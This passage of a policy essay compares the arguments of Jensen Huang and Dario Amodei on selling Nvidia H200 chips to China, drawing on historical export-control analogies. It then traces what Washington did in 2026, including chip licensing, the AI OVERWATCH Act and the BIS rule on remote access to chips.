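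His claim about the best models soon became outdated. Four months later, Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from the public, and by late 2026 the leading developers all had stronger models than the ones they sold. A consumer product can also be risky because so many people use it. At Davos, Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, called new uses of AI uniquely "perilous", Bloomberg reported. She was worried about the threat that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, pose to secure apps.

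Using a model is also different from owning the chips, because a company that rents out a model can still refuse a request. Amodei can therefore sell access to Claude to the public and object to selling H200s to China without contradicting himself.

At Stanford, Huang also said that the Chinese military will avoid American AI technology, just as the Pentagon avoids Chinese systems. The Chinese military has good reason to keep American chips out of its missiles, but less reason to avoid training models on them, because a finished model is a file that can run on Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese universities with deep ties to the defense industry have bought servers with Nvidia's A100s, and C4ADS found similar purchases continuing into January 2026.

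### Whether China's own production makes a sale harmless

Huang's answer that China can make its own chips depends on how many of Nvidia's chips Huawei would replace. If Huawei would supply every chip that Nvidia doesn't, then d is 1, sales add nothing to China's compute, and America might as well take the revenue. Patel asked Huang why he expected Huawei to replace Nvidia's chips fully when the H200 was two or three times as good as the 910C. Huang replied, "They use twice as many."

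Chinese companies can use twice as many chips only if someone makes them. In 2026 Huawei could not meet demand at home, so H200s would probably have displaced few Chinese chips, and most would have added to China's total. Huang's answer would be much stronger in a year when Chinese factories had spare capacity.

North Korea makes its own nuclear weapons, but few people would conclude that America could therefore sell it more without harm. A buyer's own production makes a sale less important, but the sale is harmless only if the buyer's production falls by as much as its imports rise.

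Huang and Patel also had different ideas of how danger grows. Huang said that China already had more than "the amount of threshold they need" for the attacks Patel feared. If so, more chips would make little difference, just as a country with enough bombs gains little from another. Patel denied that there was any key threshold and said that "any marginal compute is helpful." Huang called this reasoning extreme and accused Patel of believing that America would lose everything if China got any compute at all, but Patel had said only that a little more compute does a little more harm.

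The danger from AI chips depends partly on a threshold and partly on quantity. A country either has a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software or it doesn't, but once it has one, the number of systems it can attack in a week depends on how many copies it can run. Models also tend to improve gradually with more training compute. China's existing stock of chips therefore makes some dangers unavoidable, but further sales can still add to the risk.

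When Patel asked why Chinese companies buy from Nvidia if they can make chips themselves, Huang answered, "Because our chips are better." That advantage would make a sale attractive to Chinese customers and a concern to Amodei.

### Enriched uranium and other dual-use goods

Patel's uranium comparison is closer than Amodei's, but he got one fact wrong: America and other countries do export enriched uranium. The isotope that sustains a chain reaction makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. Most power stations need fuel with 3% to 5%, and weapons usually need about 90%. Since President Dwight Eisenhower launched the Atoms for Peace program in the 1950s, America has sold reactors and low-enriched fuel to countries that promise to use them peacefully.

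The American company Westinghouse also sold China four AP1000 power reactors in a deal that included the technology behind them, and the first began operating in 2018. Chinese engineers have since developed a larger reactor based on the design. The deal gave Westinghouse business for some years but did not keep China dependent on it, and Amodei expects chip sales to have the same result.

The uranium comparison can support controlled sales as well as a ban. Exporters can accept the risk of selling uranium partly because international inspectors in most buyers' countries weigh the material, seal containers and compare records. They can do this because uranium is a physical substance and a country needs a certain amount of it for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency's working figure is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, but nobody can give an equivalent figure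 for AI chips.

Chips would also be harder to inspect than nuclear fuel. Inspectors could confirm that 10,000 H200s were still in the right building, but not whether people had used them to design medicines or to search for weaknesses in a power grid. The laboratory tests in the January rule cannot show how the chips are used, because they end before the chips leave for China.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker looked for ways around this problem by studying how governments had checked compliance with nuclear agreements and whether similar checks could work for AI that depends on thousands of specialized chips. He concluded that the difficulties could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors had managed before, but only after a lot of preparation. Governments would need ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets and would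 have to start building the system before they needed it, but no such system was in place when the 2026 sales began.

The nuclear comparison is also a poor guide to who should get chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, recommends guarding AI chips much as governments guard the material for nuclear weapons, chiefly to keep the chips from terrorists and other rogue actors. For rivalry between great powers, it proposes deterrence, in which each country knows that the others could sabotage any attempt to dominate them with AI. China would mostly fall under deterrence, but the comparison with North Korea groups it with the rogue actors.

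Machine tools may be a closer match for AI chips than nuclear weapons are, because they are not weapons themselves and factories use them to make all kinds of things. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, secretly sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines for about $17 million, in violation of Western export rules. American officials said the machines helped the Soviet navy make quieter propellers, which made its submarines harder to find. Hardly anyone thought the company's revenue made up for the damage, which supports Amodei's claim about profit without relying on the nuclear comparison. But Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines went into use, so people argued over how much harm the sale had done. It is similarly hard to judge how much harm selling H200s to China would do, because China is already making progress.

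Supercomputers are the closest comparison to AI chips. In the late 1980s, Washington let India buy a supercomputer from the American company Cray for weather forecasting but blocked the sale of a more powerful model, fearing that India would use it to design nuclear weapons and missiles. India set up a government center to build its own supercomputers and finished one in 1991, using processors from a British company. In the following years, Washington repeatedly raised the speed limits on computer exports because ordinary machines kept catching up with the restricted ones.

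India's attempt to buy an American supercomputer had most features of the chip dispute. The product had both peaceful and military uses, the seller offered a weaker version, and the refusal encouraged India to make its own, as Huang would predict. Yet India's machine did not drive American supercomputers from the world market, so a refusal can lead a buyer to build its own product without becoming a serious international rival. India was, however, a much smaller manufacturer than China is now.

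The supercomputer comparison fails on the point Amodei cares about most, which is that AI may replace scientists and design its own successors. Cray supercomputers helped scientists with calculations, but nobody expected them to do either. If AI does both within a few years, past disputes over supercomputer exports will be a poor guide to how much damage a short delay can prevent. Otherwise, they are probably a better guide than anything in the history of nuclear weapons.

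### Who gains from each argument

Many people dismiss Amodei or Huang by pointing to his business. Daniel Miessler, a security writer, accepted Huang's argument in the April interview for keeping China reliant on American technology. But Miessler (2026), *Jensen vs. Dwarkesh on China Chips*, complained that Huang would not consider the danger of giving a rival better chips now. He attributed this to Huang's financial interest in not understanding it.

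Huang makes the same kind of charge against companies that warn about AI. He said in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) that "some of the companies hope that the government would be helpful" in creating rules to their advantage. He didn't name the companies. Axios noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had pressed Washington to take the risks of advanced AI seriously, and that Nvidia was a major supplier to both.

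Anthropic and Nvidia were quarrelling before the H200 decision. On April 30, 2025, Anthropic called for tighter controls and described smugglers hiding chips in "prosthetic baby bumps". Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*). In June, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, and suggested that Amodei thought AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). Amodei called that an "outrageous lie" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*).

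Nvidia had a commercial reason to make chip smuggling sound absurd, and Anthropic had one to make it sound alarming, so their motives reveal little about who was right. The story about baby bumps didn't show how many chips were involved either. Later estimates put the total at hundreds of thousands by the end of 2025, so Anthropic was right about the size of the problem. The evidence came from customs records, court cases and dealers' sales.

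Nvidia's interest is easier to see. Besides the money from Chinese orders, the company benefits when governments and the public regard AI as ordinary infrastructure, like roads or electricity, that every country should buy. Yet Huang is willing to compare AI with nuclear weapons when the comparison makes AI sound desirable. *Jensen Huang says sovereign AI development tops nuclear weapons* (Ho, 2026) reports that he ranked a country's own AI above such weapons. Something can be important to a country without being dangerous to others, so he isn't contradicting himself. But if AI matters that much to a country's strength, it is reasonable to ask which countries America should help to get it.

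A shortage of chips in China helps Anthropic by holding back cheaper rivals to Claude. Anthropic also buys computing power that runs on Nvidia chips, so it may prefer not to compete with Chinese buyers for them. The nuclear comparison can also help Anthropic, because calling AI that powerful may convince customers and investors that its product is worth paying for.

Amodei also took a risk by attacking the policy. Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) pointed out the next day that Nvidia was a major investor in his company, and he was criticizing a decision by the administration that regulates it. People seldom antagonize a supplier, an investor and a government at once for purely commercial reasons, so this is some evidence that he meant what he said. It is not very strong evidence, because Nvidia was unlikely to turn away such a large customer and Anthropic's reputation for caution is part of its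 commercial appeal.

In November 2026, Huang resigned for a time amid reports that foreign intelligence had targeted him, which gave critics a more personal reason to distrust him. Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised the company's secrets or national security. The Ringer's *The Biggest Lie in the Jensen Huang Story* (2026) asked what was going on when America's AI leaders called China an existential threat while its leading chip company helped China stay in the race. In 2025, Nvidia's general counsel had called the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls to ask about an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, according to Croucher's *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (2026). Megaspeed denies that its chips reached China.

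These reports are a good reason to scrutinize Nvidia's dealings with its customers and regulators, but they are irrelevant to whether software written for CUDA is hard to move to Huawei's chips. Huang had been making that argument in public for years, and anyone can test it without knowing his motives.

Each man's motives help show what he is likely to leave out. Huang talks at length about developers but discussed what the extra compute could do only when pressed. Amodei describes that compute vividly but treats the possible benefits of selling it as nothing more than profit and something to boast about. Their admissions deserve more weight because each goes against the speaker's interest. Huang admitted to Patel that Nvidia would be sending China compute, and Amodei admitted to Schneider that China would probably catch up in chips.

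## What Washington did between January and December 2026

In 2026, the Trump administration licensed H200 sales to China for reasons close to Huang's, then restricted the renting of American chips abroad for reasons close to Amodei's. Congress, meanwhile, moved toward a temporary ban on selling China any chip better than the H200.

### The administration's reasons for selling

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the bluntest case for sales in July 2025, when the H20 was about to go back on the market. He told CNBC that America should sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack." Amodei seems to be answering this remark in his footnote about addiction. Kessler and Sacks later defended the H200 decision on similar grounds in milder language.

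Trump gave different reasons in his post of December 2025. He promised jobs, manufacturing and money for taxpayers, and complained that the Biden administration had made companies spend billions on degraded chips that nobody wanted. Huang had made the same complaint about degraded chips earlier that month.

Jobs and tariff revenue are the kind of gain Amodei mocked when he talked about Boeing's profit. Chinese dependence on American chips is a strategic benefit, and could justify accepting some danger if sales produced it.

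The January rule suggests that officials did not accept all of Huang's case. He says China already has all the chips it needs, but if officials had believed that, they would have had little reason to cap the quantity or ask for lists of remote users.

In June, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping America's lead in AI. "That lead is not irreversible, it has to be sustained," he said, as quoted by ABC News. Selling chips to China while withholding the machines that make them is consistent if the aim is to keep China dependent on American chips, because a buyer that cannot make its own has to keep buying. But for the same reason, imported chips would displace few Chinese ones and would mostly add to China's compute.

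### How many chips officials approved

The House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures on H200 licensing on November 19. By May 11, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs to companies with Chinese ties, across 21 applications, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million.

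The approved total is almost exactly CNAS's estimate of the maximum under the January rule, about 890,000 chips. The match may be a coincidence, because the cap rises with American sales, but officials clearly licensed chips on the scale of the full quota. The companies had requested about four times as many, more than the 3 million McGuire assumed in his warning about large exports. Some requests may have been optimistic, since an applicant loses little by asking for too much.

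Nvidia shipped roughly 80,000 chips in the quarter ending in October, about 9% of the approved number. A lack of American licenses therefore doesn't explain the low sales. Beijing's restrictions and Nvidia's limited supply are more likely causes, although Nvidia also said that licensing took more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions.

The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon has identified all four as having ties to the Chinese military. The January rule bars military use and military users but allows sales to commercial companies, so these approvals don't automatically break it. But officials were trusting the companies to keep the chips from their military connections, which an outsider would find hard to check.

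A BIS spokesperson said the figures showed the agency's "long track record of transparency with Congress", but many members had already decided they wanted more than information.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

On January 21, the day after Amodei's interview with Bloomberg, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, had introduced the bill the previous month. It would give his committee and the Senate Banking Committee 30 days to review a license for advanced chips and a chance to block the sale, much as Congress reviews major arms sales.

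The bill adopts part of Amodei's comparison by treating chips like arms. But Congress has never stopped an arms sale through this kind of review, because a president who supports the sale can veto the resolution against it. A review might make officials more careful, since they would have to defend each license in public, but it would do little to stop a president determined to sell.

The bill also contains a direct ban, which would be harder to get around. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the ban would block sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Washington could still license H200 sales case by case.

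Few standalone bills pass both chambers of Congress, so supporters attached the AI OVERWATCH Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, a military policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana got it into the Senate's version in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that it was one of three export-control measures lawmakers were adding to the defense bill that month.

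By mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. In September, Nvidia and AMD had pressed the White House and senior Commerce officials to have the chip provisions removed or softened, according to Politico reporting summarized in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Both companies used Huang's argument that broad restrictions would speed up China's own chipmaking and deprive American industry of a large market.

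That month, Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, attended the state dinner for Xi in Washington. The White House expected Huang to attend a meeting on AI a week later with Trump and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson. Before Xi's visit, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, had written to Trump asking him to confirm that Huang would not take part in the negotiations. She wanted Nvidia to stop selling advanced chips to China altogether, which the AI OVERWATCH Act would not require.

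The lobbying had not succeeded by early December. On December 3, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal, citing Bloomberg, describes Scott as the last lawmaker who had to approve the measures before they could join the final package. House and Senate leaders had already agreed and expected to release the text within days. The ban was likely, but both chambers still had to pass the package and Trump had to sign it.

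If the ban begins in December 2026, it will last until at least the middle of 2028. Amodei thinks powerful AI will probably arrive within that period, so the delay matters much more to him than to someone who expects it later. The ban also removes CNAS's main worry, that Washington would apply the H200 policy to Blackwell.

Huang loses less from an 18-month ban than from a permanent one. By mid-2028 Blackwell will be an older product, as the H200 was when Trump allowed its sale, and Washington could then license Blackwell sales on the same grounds.

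### The rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised companies in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that Nvidia was not allowed to sell to it. In guidance of May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a license to sell advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company was based. The guidance did not cover rentals from companies that were not Chinese.

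The Bureau of Industry and Security released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) in mid-November, and it took effect on November 19. It is an interim final rule, which means it applies while the government collects comments that may lead to changes. The rule has two main requirements.

The first requires anyone exporting advanced chips to get a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to supply a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies. It covers data centers in any foreign country and any customer whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It also covers moving chips from one foreign country to another, or from one owner to another within a country. BIS will decide applications case by case.

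The rule controls chips according to how a data center will use them, though a rental agreement is still not an export by itself. If a company in Japan bought chips for Japanese customers and later wanted to rent most of them to a Chinese developer, it would need a license for the change, even though the chips would not move.

The second requirement covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of chips being diverted to China. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any customer in these countries unless the customer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States. Exporters must report sales that use this exemption. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list.

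### Where the limit falls

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a "significant volume" means a total processing performance (TPP) above 12,000,000. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H200s, or 95 ordinary servers. The limit applies to a single data center or to several that are linked and operate as one.

With 760 H200s, a Chinese company could repeat DeepSeek's famous final training run in about five months. Training a frontier model of the end of 2026 on the same chips would take more than 400 years, under the assumptions used earlier for a cluster of 100,000 H200s. The limit therefore allows small models and research but not frontier training.

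The limit is less effective against inference. A company can split inference among many data centers because one user's request does not depend on another's. If several unconnected data centers in Europe each rented the company 700 H200s, none would cross the limit. In the five named countries, the separate license requirement would make this harder.

Recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose products and videos for each user, are exempt because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. The exemption spares large Chinese businesses a lot of disruption, but a customer could use the same chips to recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night. BIS would again depend on the data center's owner to know what the customer was doing.

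Data centers that were already renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions." Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", which is fair given the advice BIS had published since 2009.

The rule applies only to exports and to movements abroad, so it does not stop Chinese companies from using data centers in the United States. Those data centers would at least be subject to American courts and inspections.

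### Whose reasoning the remote-access rule used

In explaining the rule, BIS says that computing power can help train models that support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. This is broadly Amodei's argument, because it treats access to compute as the danger, regardless of who makes the chips. The vocabulary has also moved closer to his. An executive order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so the rule refers to restricting "SI" chips.

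Huang's argument also appears in the announcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the United States "is committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology" while keeping sensitive technology from people who would misuse it. The rule makes it harder to promote adoption in Southeast Asia, because a Malaysian company now has to wait for a license to buy American chips and has alternatives, including Huawei.

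The same press release says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he was frustrated by the Commerce Department's delay in restricting exports to Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation.

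Officials had been working on such controls for months before Huang resigned from Nvidia on November 12. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported plans to show a version to industry as early as September. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. The scandal probably hastened the rule and may have changed who wrote it.

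Companies reacted quickly. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Korean report that Nanos and colleagues cite. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there they could not deliver servers the customers had already ordered, some data centers with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips, and banks delayed loans. These reports are early, but they suggest the rule was reducing the supply of rented chips well before the 90 days ended.

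### Nvidia stops shipping the H200

[Name to be verified] resigned after allegations of an affair with an executive at Megaspeed, ABC News reported. He later admitted to an affair. American intelligence agencies reportedly suspected the woman of spying for China. None of this is evidence for or against his argument about chip sales.

Colette Kress replaced him as interim chief executive. On a November 17 earnings call, she said Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed data-center products to China from its Hopper family, which includes the H200. She didn't say why, or whether the halt was permanent, according to a Reuters report that Ya Libnan reprinted as *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Three days later, a spokesperson confirmed that shipments had stopped despite the government's approval.

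On the day of the call, Nvidia also announced a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risks, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Harvey Jones, the board's new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia most likely halted the sales because they made up about 2% of data-center revenue and were no longer worth the political trouble. Weak Chinese demand or difficulty with Beijing's permits could also have contributed.

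The administration did not ask for a wider ban. On November 20, Bessent told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that "the remote access has been curtailed." He saw no need for further limits on older chips such as the H200. His position distinguishes remote access from chip sales, while Amodei's argument treats them alike. A Chinese developer can get compute from a rented Blackwell chip in Singapore or an H200 in Shanghai, but only the H200 sale is subject to the tariff and a cap on quantity.

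Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23, 11 days after he resigned. ABC News reported that it did so at Trump's behest. As of early December, the company had not announced that H200 shipments had resumed. The licenses and the January rule remained in place, so Nvidia could presumably resume shipping without a new decision from Washington if its licenses were still valid and Beijing let the chips in.

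### What lawmakers heard in December

On December 1, members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House committee on China interviewed Huang behind closed doors. In his written statement, he again argued for sales within limits set by national security and warned that America could not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China."

The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public two days later. According to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Scott opened by describing the problems of smuggling, intermediaries in other countries, and remote access. He wanted to know whether the country could trust companies like Nvidia "without perpetual oversight", and said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant records.

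Each of these is a way around the rules. Someone could agree with Huang that Washington should license the H200 and with Scott that Nvidia should have done more to stop illegal sales. If anything, a policy of limited sales depends on compliance more than a total ban does, because officials have to distinguish permitted chips and customers from forbidden ones.

But Scott also said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut." Taken literally, that would also end licensed H200 sales and go further than the bill he endorsed the same day. He told Huang that profit would never come before patriotism, which reflects much the same principle as Amodei's remark about Boeing.

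Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to the legal sales as well. She said that Huang had spent years raising his company's profits "by putting America's national security at risk" and asked why the government had let him. According to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* (2026), she accused him of lying to the public and investors to justify sales, and other lawmakers also accused him of lying about chip sales in China. Nvidia had said in November that its H200 shipments were legal and that BIS had authorized them.

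Huang told the senators that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's job is to comply. That is a reasonable answer about the H200, which the government had approved, but it omits that he and Nvidia had spent much of the year trying to influence the government's policy.

### How far Amodei and Huang had moved

Huang's case had changed little since January. He put more weight on national security limits in December, but he had told reporters a year earlier that Nvidia wanted to balance security with competing around the world. At a Korea Society dinner in September, he said that America and China were competitors and that "competitors are still able to collaborate". He had similarly called in April for the two countries to talk about the uses of AI. Nvidia, however, had stopped making the sales he was defending.

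Amodei's view of chip sales had not changed either. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he again asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China. But he had changed his view of what American companies could do in the meantime. In Davos he had said foreign competition kept him from slowing down, but in September he called for the industry to slow down anyway.

He went further on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announcing that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He also outlined a law that would require outside testing of frontier models and let the government block risky training. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he still opposed a general pause.

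Trump had rejected this approach before the second essay appeared. He said in September that America would not "put on brakes for AI" and was "way ahead of China", according to Mills. If the lead is that large, it weakens his objection to slowing down, because America could wait a few months and still be ahead.

The proposed wait shows how Amodei's two policies depend on each other. With China six to nine months behind, American developers could wait 60 to 90 days once and keep most of their lead. Repeating the wait for every new model could use up that lead unless Chinese developers slowed down too. On the rough estimate given earlier, a full quota of H200s would shorten China's lag by almost two months, about the same as a 60-day wait.
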